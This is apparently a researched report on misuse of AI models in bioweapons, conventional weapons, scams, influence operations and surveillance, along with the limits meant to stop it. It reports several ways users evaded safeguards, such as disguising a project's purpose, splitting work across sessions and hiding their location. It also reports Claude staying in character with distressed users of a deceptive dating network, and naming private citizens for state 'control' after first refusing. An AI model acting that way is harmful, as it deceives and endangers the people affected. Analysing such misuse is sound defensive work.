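In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing research that would have given a virus new or stronger properties. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days and later sent sensitive requests to other companies' models. Claude also helped edit later documents from the same research, so the classifier had blocked particular requests without stopping the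 project.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among its weakest. Anthropic judged that the two models gave mainly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies. That seems plausible given the models' abilities, but it is Anthropic's own estimate, with no comparison group.

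Safeguards allowed most of the work in the other three cases. Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour for a reseller's customer. The classifiers didn't block it because the application focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to stop novices from recreating known weapons, not experts from studying new compounds, so most of this research went ahead. One researcher told Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports. This could indicate harmful intent, but scientists also keep unpublished work secret for ordinary reasons.

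Anthropic's 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts. Some had notable dual-use potential, but most were ordinary science, so blocking all biology would have mainly stopped legitimate work even in this group.

### The case for trusted access, and its cost

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both allow beneficial research and prevent harm in advanced biology. A vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may need the same answer, so a classifier that checks only the request has to block both or allow both. Anthropic argues that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access, supported by information about users' institutions and records that investigators can search.

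The first half of this argument is convincing, because in the venom and toxin cases even Anthropic's investigators, who had far more context than a classifier, did not determine what the researchers intended.

Trusted access may not solve the problem. Anthropic itself gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. An identity check would have confirmed that they were scientists, and they could have honestly described their own purpose without revealing that of the programme. A company would have to judge the institution, and perhaps the government behind it, as well as the person.

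People can also misuse access that a company has given them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic later used a model to search the affected chats, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but it depends on the model having flagged the right chats. Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

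As a precaution against misuse, Claude Fable 5 at launch diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model, including those from legitimate researchers. TheZvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this would frustrate biologists, but the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

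In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported that it diverted about 85% fewer biology-related requests. This mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so according to Anthropic it wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. The 85% figure doesn't show how many requests were still diverted by mistake, or whether more harmful requests got through than before.

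Anthropic has since started a verification programme for life scientists. In an announcement about support for researchers, it said it was also working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models and had enrolled its first participants. Biologists and chemists outside such programmes could use only its less powerful Opus-class models. These arrangements favour researchers at established institutions. Scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate can't qualify, even if their work is harmless.

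Trusted access is probably still better than a classifier alone, because it lets at least some of the blocked research resume. As in cybersecurity, the case for it is strongest for the most capable models.

### Limits outside the model

Some of the most useful controls don't depend on AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum argues that safeguards on one company's models may become obsolete if other developers release equally capable models without them. Controls on materials or laboratories would still work if that happened.

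Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it is where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it. Before filling an order, a company can use software to compare the requested sequence with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a close match, a specialist checks whether it matters, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The company can also check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. It then fills the order, asks for more information or refuses.

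The main weakness of DNA screening is that it relies on comparison with known sequences. Biological AI models can design sequences that work like natural ones but don't resemble any of them, and Chan and colleagues warn that similarity-based screening may miss these. Suppliers can update their software when researchers find such a gap, but updates don't help if a supplier doesn't screen its orders, and laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own benchtop machines.

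Laboratory oversight covers people who already have the skills and equipment. An institution can review risky experiments before they start, restrict entry to high-security laboratories and track dangerous samples. These checks can catch an insider whom an AI company would have approved, but only if the institution is willing to enforce them. Some of the research in Anthropic's cases had state support, and a local review committee may have little power over work that its own government wants.

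Governments can also restrict materials and equipment. Those in the Australia Group coordinate export controls on goods that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. According to Anthropic, some of the compounds that could have been generated in its fourth case derive from toxins on the group's control list. Export controls are less useful when someone can get the material in their own country or already has it, as established laboratories often do.

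### What is known about chemistry

In 2023, two research systems showed that language models could direct laboratory chemistry. ChemCrow connected GPT-4 to specialist software and a robotic platform to plan and carry out the production of chemicals. Coscientist used GPT-4 to design, run and improve reactions on automated equipment. That model is now long out of date, and neither study tested whether such an agent would help a novice make a weapon.

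Much of the more recent evidence comes from knowledge tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that all the leading models it tested beat the human expert score of 43.3% on the chemistry questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Most also failed to refuse many dangerous requests. Amazon's evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite added a test with images of chemicals, for which experts wrote some questions that the model should answer and others that it should refuse.

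Amazon's planning study is the main evidence about people, and it found no uplift in chemistry by its own standard. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts had to estimate whether they would work. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a novice with AI tried to make and handle a dangerous chemical. The attempt could fail in ways that a written plan doesn't reveal.

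Developers' risk ratings don't fill this gap. Anthropic and OpenAI each put chemical and biological weapons in a single category, so a high rating could rest mostly on evidence from biology. Grouping them makes some sense because the two fields share safeguards and some obstacles. But Amazon's expert ratings suggest that a model could be much more helpful in one field than the other.

Chemistry safeguards face a similar dual-use problem, because someone may ask about a toxic substance in order to make it, dispose of it or treat a person exposed to it. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) proposes classifying the user's intent separately from screening the molecule. This should help with honest questions about dangerous substances, but users can still misstate their purpose.

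International law also takes purpose into account. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical unless the holder intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and has a suitable type and amount for that use. The ban can therefore apply to a newly designed poison that isn't on the treaty's lists. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, checks governments' declarations and inspects chemical plants. Inspectors can look for physical evidence without knowing whether anyone used AI. But routine inspections take place at sites that governments have declared, so they wouldn't cover a site where an individual was working in secret.

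## How is misuse in weapons development and procurement assessed and limited?

In chemistry, researchers have tested written plans but have few real projects to study. For conventional weapons, which include missiles, armed drones, bombs and the software that aims them, the evidence comes mainly from real projects. Anthropic's September report describes six, but it has no comparison group to show what the people involved could have done without AI.

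Governments, UN panels and outside investigators used to uncover weapons programmes by piecing together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI company can detect a programme earlier, while people are still writing the software.

### A rocket, a drone swarm and a list of targets

The project that came closest to a working weapon was in northern Yemen, where a group ran three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, places the group in territory controlled by the Houthis, an armed movement.

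The group used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance and control software. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's work. The group already had hardware and knew how to work with it, so the agents supplied the software skills it lacked. Safeguards blocked many requests, but the group got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work across sessions.

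The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The failure doesn't show that Claude's help was poor, since early rocket tests often fail and the cause could have been the hardware.

In May 2026, a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, began work on software for a swarm of explosive drones. The team used Claude Code to write and test code for coordinating the drones and steering them to a target. They designed the swarm to select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They trained the image-recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine.

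The team had its own circuit boards, rented computing power and appeared to have ties to a regional university. It claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. It tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real boards. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* points out that nobody knows whether the drones ever flew, so the ability to kill without human approval was part of the design but has not been demonstrated.

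A military researcher in China with links to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to help build the targeting software. Its roughly 16 connected programs analysed an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts and ranked which to jam or attack first. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. This project required military knowledge more than hardware, and the researcher presumably had extensive military knowledge. The software went through 12 versions, but Anthropic did not report that any military unit had used it.

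In another Chinese case, Claude mostly did paperwork for a system to defend ships against torpedoes. The user had it draft a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and criticise each draft in the role of a hostile expert. Claude also wrote parts of the control software. The proposal was meant to persuade the Chinese navy, so faster drafting could lead to an earlier decision even if the engineering went no faster.

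GNET argues that the Yemeni group and the Russian freelancers, working independently, both used AI to make up for a shortage of specialists, and that more armed groups may follow. That is plausible, but two cases that Anthropic selected can't establish a trend.

### Why progress is not the same as uplift

Anthropic used two engineering tools to judge how far the projects had progressed. One is the systems engineering V, a diagram of a project's stages. The left side of the V shows engineers turning requirements into detailed designs, the bottom shows them building the parts, and the right side shows them combining the parts and testing the result against the original requirements.

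The other tool is the technology readiness level, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA developed. At level 1, researchers have observed only a basic principle. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in real use. Anthropic placed the Yemeni group's work on the V and used both tools to assess the drone swarm.

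It presented these assessments under the heading "Weapons development uplift", but they measure how far a project got. Uplift is how much further or faster a project gets because of AI. In a hypothetical case, an experienced team reaches level 6 with an agent and would have reached level 5 without one, while a group of beginners reaches level 4 instead of level 1. The beginners received more uplift, even though the experienced team has the more dangerous weapon. Someone who knew only the final levels would probably conclude that the experienced team received more.

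Anthropic considers uplift in speed, scale and depth. In the torpedo case, it argues that Claude shortened the work, but it doesn't know how long the same person would have taken without Claude. In the Yemen case, it also had a limited view of the overall programme, so its estimate of progress is also uncertain.

Readiness is still worth measuring because it helps investigators decide what is urgent. A group about to launch a rocket needs attention sooner than one still writing a proposal, however much AI helped either.

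### Testing models as weapons engineers

Anthropic published its evaluations alongside the cases. In the weapons tests, a model wrote software for a simulated small drone that had to hit a vehicle, drop a weight on a target or find its way when satellite navigation failed. After each flight, the model received the kind of data an engineer would get from a real test and could revise its code. It had 12 or 15 flights per attempt, depending on the task.

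The table gives success rates for five models. Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model, and the others are versions of Claude.

| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a car moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit a vehicle, across all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
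| Drop within five metres of a slow-moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Missed most |
| The same, with a weaving target and gusting wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

None of the models could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, surrounded by decoys or trying to escape. When satellite navigation cut out, Opus 5 got the drone within five metres of its destination on about a third of flights. No model succeeded on the hardest navigation test, which fed the drone false positions.

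Opus 5 did best on most of these tasks, although the Mythos models are more powerful overall. A company that restricted only its most powerful models would therefore have left the model that was best at programming drones available to everyone.

Anthropic regards the results as a minimum, because the models had no internet access, ready-made solutions or human partner. However, the simulation was easier than reality in some ways. Its graphics were simple, and in the vehicle test the model started with the target already marked. The Yemeni group had also run flight simulations, but its rocket still appears to have failed. The tests compared models with one another but not with human engineers, and they did not measure uplift directly.

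### Testing models as intelligence analysts

An attacker has to find a target before aiming a weapon at it. Intelligence agencies call this work targeting, which includes identifying a person or site of interest and locating it. Anthropic argues that the cost of analysts' time has protected many people and facilities better than secrecy has.

One test used simulated social media accounts from two fictional protest movements. In 200 tasks, models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people would interest an investigator. Mythos Preview did best. Kimi K3 linked accounts about as well as the leading models in the easy and medium tasks but fell behind in the hard ones. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person around two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its analysis in about 11 minutes.

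In another test, models had to locate 6,000 photographs without search or hidden location data. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, compared with 181 km for Opus 5 and 385 km for Kimi K3. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places from street images, have a median error of 151 km. The comparison with human players is rough because they saw different pictures and could look around each scene.

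The models also tried to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts, this time with a restricted search tool. The median error was about 20 km for the best models and 31 km for Sonnet 5. At least one model reliably placed 135 users within a kilometre of home. Of these, 95 had mentioned something revealing, such as a street or a university hall, and 17 had revealed their location through dialect, local events or similar clues. Anthropic thinks the other 23 were mostly lucky guesses.

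A location estimate that is off by 20 km could help an agency decide where to look, but it is far too imprecise to aim a weapon. Anthropic did not test whether models could locate someone on a battlefield in near real time. The results are more relevant to surveillance, where an investigator has time to follow up on a rough estimate.

### A purchasing manager in Moscow

People can also misuse AI to buy parts for weapons programmes. In one case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for the Russian government and defence industry. The goods included German magnetic sensors, several thousand solar wafers for spacecraft and oxygen systems for aircrew. The same person was also arranging to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

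Claude looked for suppliers, wrote requests for quotes in three languages, drafted tender documents and used browser agents to collect prices for about 40 items per tender. A hotel manager buying towels would make many of the same requests. The agent replaced clerical labour for someone who already had the job, the customers and at least some of the contracts.

Briefings for the manager's director revealed the project. They acknowledged that European trade controls blocked direct supply and described sending the goods through another country to get around them. The emails to suppliers did not name the real customers, so someone who read only those emails might have taken the sender for an ordinary research organisation looking for equipment. Detection therefore depended on connecting the emails with the briefings.

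Even with the briefings, Anthropic could not confirm the identity of every final customer. One order was described as already shipped, but Anthropic did not establish whether the goods arrived or ended up in a weapon.

The remaining case was also hard to judge from single requests. A Chinese defence writer used Claude to research microwave weapons and their suppliers in public sources, and then to prepare briefings for senior officials. Journalists and academics do much the same research for their own readers.

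### How well do the limits work?

Anthropic has introduced classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons. It expects them to be imperfect because the engineering is dual-use. They will probably work best on tasks with an obvious purpose, such as choosing when a drone should detonate. General flight software is harder to judge because civilian drones need it too. Requests for price quotes are even harder to judge.

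Looking at a user's other work may not help much in assessing misuse. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone team, and eight of them were used only for ordinary freelance work.

Anthropic says that banning every account it could link to a weapons developer shut down the whole operation. The bans may have ended the work on Claude, but the people involved kept whatever they had already made. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. The Chinese targeting researcher was already running another model on an internal network and had connected the software to it.

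Regional restrictions did not keep these users out either. Five of the six cases were in China or Russia, where Anthropic's rules don't allow access, and both Russian groups disguised their location. But the restrictions give the company grounds to ban an account without proving what its owner intended. The torpedo work violated both the regional rules and the ban on weapons work.

Export controls apply to parts and equipment, so they can work whichever AI model a buyer uses. In the Moscow case, they forced the buyer to go through intermediaries, which added cost and created more records for investigators. They are much weaker when other countries sell similar parts. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence examined a Russian V2U attack drone in 2025 and found that most of its components came from China. Consumer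 electronics are also difficult to control, and the Yemeni rocket used a computer comparable to the one in a phone.

### When weapons work is legal

States may lawfully develop many kinds of weapons, subject to treaties and the laws of war. The torpedo project broke Anthropic's usage policy, which prohibits weapons design and development. But the work was probably legal in China, and its purpose was to protect ships, so it is debatable whether it counts as misuse in the sense of deliberate harm.

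The legal position in the Yemeni case is much clearer if the group was working for the Houthis, on whom the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo in 2015. In the procurement case, legality depends on the country. A European company that knowingly helped could be breaking the law, while the Russian buyer might not be violating any law at home.

The US military has used Claude for work that resembles some of the banned projects. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to help identify targets and simulate battles during strikes on Iran. Hours earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes that dispute as a showdown over the military's potential use of lethal autonomous weapons.

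Requiring a human to approve each target is only a partial safeguard. Asaro, an expert quoted by Scientific American, says that people who choose from an AI-generated list provide some supervision, but may come to depend on the AI and check its suggestions too little.

A classifier that detects targeting software can't determine whether the customer has legal authority to use it, so a company has to decide which governments and contractors it will serve, and for what. Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing of the most capable models would not settle this, because it focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, and does not include conventional weapons.

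## How is misuse in fraud, influence operations and surveillance assessed and limited?

Agents can do much of the work in fraud, influence operations and surveillance, but the harm is hard to measure. An AI company can count the messages its model wrote, but it usually can't see whether the people targeted lost money, changed their minds or went to prison.

### A dating network full of invented people

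In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that an app studio in China had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. The studio advertised the apps as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Matching that output would take about 350 people, each writing a message a minute for eight hours every day.

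American users swiped through a feed in which roughly three in four profiles were AI. Messaging used up a quota, and users bought refills with in-app coins. The studio hired real people for tasks that Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls and following users back on social media, which made the whole feed more convincing. A small model from another company suggested replies that these workers could send with one tap, and a third model produced the profile pictures, so each AI company saw only its own part of the business.

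No single exchange revealed the deception, because Claude's instructions and flirting looked like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, whose users know that the character is artificial. The fraud lay in the advertising, the charges and the user's false belief, none of which appeared in the conversation. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its replies.

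Reading a whole conversation would have helped only a little, for the same reason. The clearest evidence was the pattern across the business, where thousands of personas had instructions never to admit they were automated. The studio made that pattern harder to see by buying access through resellers and rotating among accounts.

Anthropic did not report how much the users spent. For romance scams in general, the journalists' network ICIJ (2026) cites US Federal Trade Commission data showing more than 70,000 reports and $1.47 billion in losses in 2025, or about $20,000 per report. Those figures include scams that involved no AI and probably miss most cases like this one, since someone who overspends slightly on coins may never learn that the other person didn't exist.

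### Do AI-run scams work better than human ones?

Organised scammers took up AI gradually. Graphika, a company that investigates online deception, found little generative AI in the romance scams it studied for a 2025 report, but has seen more since. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages.

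In one scam compound division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, and senior staff then took over to extract the money. Nobody described a scam that ran from start to finish without people. Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model, but that obstacle will shrink as models get cheaper.

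OpenAI has banned a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely operated from Cambodia. *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier, 2026) lists the network's scams, which included fake romances, gold trading, gambling bonuses and fake police officers demanding fines. OpenAI notes that the people sending scam messages may themselves be victims of exploitation, so a ban can interrupt the scams without affecting the people who profit from them.

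These cases show that scammers find AI useful, but not how well it works compared with a person. Three experiments tested this. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The other two experiments tested spear phishing, the use of deceptive emails tailored to the recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 people among four groups. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to about 7,700 university staff as part of their security training.

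| Study | Measure of success | AI | Human | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | Installing the app | 46% | 18% | None |
| Heiding and colleagues | Clicking a link | 54% | 54% | 12% (control group) |
| Czybik and colleagues | Clicking a link | 10.0% | 24.2% | 3.7% to 4.1% (generic emails) |

The texting study has the most striking result, but also the least certain. Its percentages amount to roughly ten people against four. The human partners had only six hours of training, the agent and the human partners recommended different apps, and the volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day. The study is good evidence that an agent can pass as a person for a week, but much weaker evidence that it would outperform an experienced scammer.

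The phishing studies seem to conflict on whether AI matches people. Chance may explain part of the difference, because Heiding and colleagues had only about 25 people in each group. Czybik and colleagues delivered just 99 emails written by people, but even with that small sample, the true click rate for those emails was probably between 17% and 34%, well above the AI's. Their AI emails came from small models that anyone can download, so a stronger model might have done better.

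Price matters more to a criminal than this difference in click rates. Writing 100 personal emails by hand took nearly 12 hours, while the software needed about 45 seconds and three cents for each one. A 10% click rate on several thousand cheap emails yields far more clicks than a 24% rate on a hundred expensive ones. A click does not always lead to a loss, since the victim may stop before entering a password, and a second sign-in step may make a stolen password useless.

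Software can sometimes detect these messages. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. In the study by Czybik and colleagues, a university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails. The two tests used different emails, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the detector.

Romance scams are harder to detect because their early stages contain only friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues ran three content filters on 250 simulated romance-scam conversations, and none flagged a conversation for the right reason. One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, had caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and demands for money.

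### Influence operations: output, audience and opinion

An influence operation can publish thousands of articles that nobody reads, or that people read but don't believe. Anthropic measures reach with the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to rate how far a campaign has spread. The scale runs from Category One, for material that stayed within one community on one platform, to Category Six. Of the nine operations in its September report, Anthropic put one in Category One, three each in Categories Two and Three, and one in Category Four. It did not rate the ninth, which worked through Russian state media.

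A French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran one of the largest operations by output. It used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them. The sites took whichever political side suited the customer, sometimes rewriting one story with opposite slants for different audiences. Few real people responded, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

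The only operation in Category Four was much smaller. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to help write pro-Russian material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local station. The station broadcast every day and already had an audience, so the operation didn't have to build one. Local news outlets carried some of the content. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia.

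Even view counts can overstate an operation's reach. An Istanbul company used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia with about a thousand fake accounts. Its dashboards recorded millions of views, but the platform let operators choose how many artificial views to give a politician, and one request was for a million. Anthropic could not verify the figures and put this operation in Category Two as well.

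The scale is also a poor measure of operations aimed at a few chosen people. One group, which Anthropic linked to the exiled Iranian opposition movement MEK, used a shared AI agent to study about 8,400 posts by a real activist. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know that AI was involved. Another operation, which Anthropic attributes to officials of the United Arab Emirates, wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. If such material changed a diplomat's vote, it could matter more than a million views, but Anthropic couldn't confirm that the material reached its intended audience.

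None of these measures shows whether anyone changed their mind. That would require comparing people who saw the material with similar people who didn't, and AI companies have no way to do this. The best evidence comes from experiments, such as one in which AI-written propaganda persuaded readers almost as well as human-written propaganda, but the researchers showed the text to every participant. The French agency couldn't make people read its articles, so they may have been quite persuasive and still had almost no effect.

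### Governments that watch their critics

Surveillance can do severe harm without reaching a large audience. Most of the users in Anthropic's surveillance cases were governments, their contractors or companies that sell to them. Some used Claude to build surveillance software, and others used it to sort through the data they had collected.

In Mali, one consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and can generate an intelligence file on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the court order check removed from the part of the software that generates the files.

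Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units that it associates with Iran's security forces. One unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. This unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit built tools that collected the identities of social media users.

In China, one office used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month into religious figures, work that once took several teams of analysts. A local state security bureau asked for details of protests abroad, including the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and wrote a manual on using AI for its daily reports. In a related case, Claude refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, but when the user tried again, it named ten private citizens as targets for what Chinese security agencies call "control".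 This can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring.

Claude's refusals were also inconsistent in other cases. It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests to profile people but helped with much of the software. In another Chinese case, it complied over many sessions.

These cases are strong evidence that security agencies use AI to save labour, but weaker evidence of uplift, because the governments involved already watched the same groups and could buy similar tools. For example, journalists at Forbidden Stories reported in 2023 on a brochure from the surveillance vendor S2T. The product described in the brochure closely matches a system that Anthropic found someone building with Claude in 2026. Anthropic caught that project in its pilot stage and found no sign that the later stages had been used on real targets. It did not link any of these systems to a particular arrest.

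### How well agents identify people

People who post under pseudonyms have been protected because identifying them would take a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with web search could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. The users had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, and the researchers removed the identifying details before the test. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

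These people were easier to identify than most users would be, since they had never tried to hide. The agent identified between 25% and 52% of the people in two smaller sets of Reddit users. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some personal details. The agent appears to have identified 9 of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, though nobody could check the answers with certainty.

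Lermen and colleagues also built a system for matching accounts in bulk. When they set it so that 99% of its matches were correct, it linked 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older method. But it linked only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film forums. The success rate evidently depends heavily on how much a person reveals.

If the first test's rates held for 10,000 accounts, the agent would name about 6,700 people correctly and about 740 wrongly. A fraudster could ignore those mistakes, but a security agency that acted on them would question or detain hundreds of people for things somebody else had written.

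Profiling a person is easier when the investigator already has a name. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from a few details, typically a person's name and employer, and assembles a profile from public sources. Each profile took less than ten minutes and cost under $3, and more than 90% of the facts were accurate. Many of the facts came from pages, such as lists of prize winners, that a university or employer had published for harmless reasons.

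A skilled person could have found most of this information, so AI agents mainly reduce the cost of finding it. At a few dollars per person, an agency can check everyone who signed a petition instead of choosing whom to investigate.

### Which limits act in time?

Six kinds of limit apply in these domains. The entries in the table describe the usual case.

| Limit | When does it act? | Main weakness | What if a state is the misuser? |
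|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by AI companies | Before the harm if the project is still in planning, otherwise after | The company sees little outside its own service | The state keeps any finished software and can run its own model |
| Platform takedowns | After publication, though sometimes before many people see the material | Operators open new accounts | State broadcasters don't need the platform |
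| App-store review | Before people install the app | An app can hide features from reviewers | The state can distribute apps itself |
| Bank payment checks | Just before the money leaves; refunds come after | The victim wants to pay | They don't help, because surveillance needs no payment from its target |
| Privacy law | Before, by limiting collection; after, through fines | Criminals and foreign companies may ignore it | Security agencies often have exemptions |
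| Sales restrictions | Before delivery | Sellers may not know the real customer | They can block foreign suppliers but not work done at home |

AI companies can catch influence operations early because operators plan and write their material before publishing it. Anthropic stopped the French agency before it had built a real audience. But Anthropic cannot see what happens to material after it leaves its service, which is when social media platforms can start to see it. Sharing information helps to close this gap. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation that was producing political posts in batches of 50, and a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led it to the radio operation.

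Bans and takedowns rarely end an operation. The operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects this person to return.

App stores could have stopped the dating network earliest, before anyone had installed an app. To avoid this, the studio hid features during review, disguised connections between its apps and sent some payments through outside processors. Anthropic later gave Apple and Google the details. Since an app can change after approval, later checks and users' complaints probably matter as much as the first review.

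Banks have the last chance to prevent a loss, and they don't need to know whether a person or a model wrote the messages. Since October 2024, UK rules have required banks to refund most victims tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, which gives banks a reason to question unusual payments. These checks work best for large transfers to new recipients. A few dollars for dating-app coins looks like ordinary spending, and victims of romance scams may insist that the payment is genuine. Scammers can also avoid some checks by asking for cryptocurrency.

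Privacy law could limit the information that agents find. Chen and colleagues argue that the main European and Californian laws depend too much on explicit identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, when an agent can infer a person's identity from harmless fragments. This slightly understates the reach of the European law, the GDPR, which also covers people who are indirectly identifiable and takes the cost and time of identification into account. As agents make identification cheaper, the GDPR should cover more data. Enforcement is the bigger problem, because a regulator usually acts after somebody has collected the data, and the person concerned may never find out.

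### When a state is the misuser

Most of these protections depend on the authorities wanting to stop the misuse. A dissident whom the police are watching can't turn to them for help the way a fraud victim can. In Mali, the state intelligence service was the customer for software designed to avoid the country's rule requiring a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped further design work with Claude, but the platform kept running because the service had already installed it on its own computers with a local model.

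Sales restrictions are the one limit in the table aimed directly at governments. Since 2021, EU rules have required a licence to export some surveillance technology, including products not on the official list if the exporter knows the buyer intends them for repression. That year, the United States also restricted exports to NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. These rules work best for specialised products with a known buyer. A subscription to a general-purpose model is much harder to control, because a consultant can buy one and do the specialised work alone.

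AI companies' regional restrictions worked no better here than in the weapons cases. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but Iranian propaganda workers got in with foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location.

People at risk can also reveal less about themselves, and the organisations that publish information about them can remove details that link one source to another. This protects people before any harm occurs, whichever model or government is looking for them. But Lermen and colleagues point out that the posts that let an agent identify someone are often the ones that make an online community worth joining. Dissidents who post less may also be doing what the government wanted.

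## Can safeguards recognise a harmful project from its separate steps?

Safeguards can sometimes recognise a harmful project from its separate steps. In tests, monitors that read many requests together caught more harmful projects than monitors that judged each request alone. But most of those tests used simulated misuse. On a service with millions of users, even an accurate monitor would raise far more false alarms than true ones. Reading requests together also requires a company to keep records of what users ask, though nearly all of them have done nothing wrong.

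### What a single request leaves out

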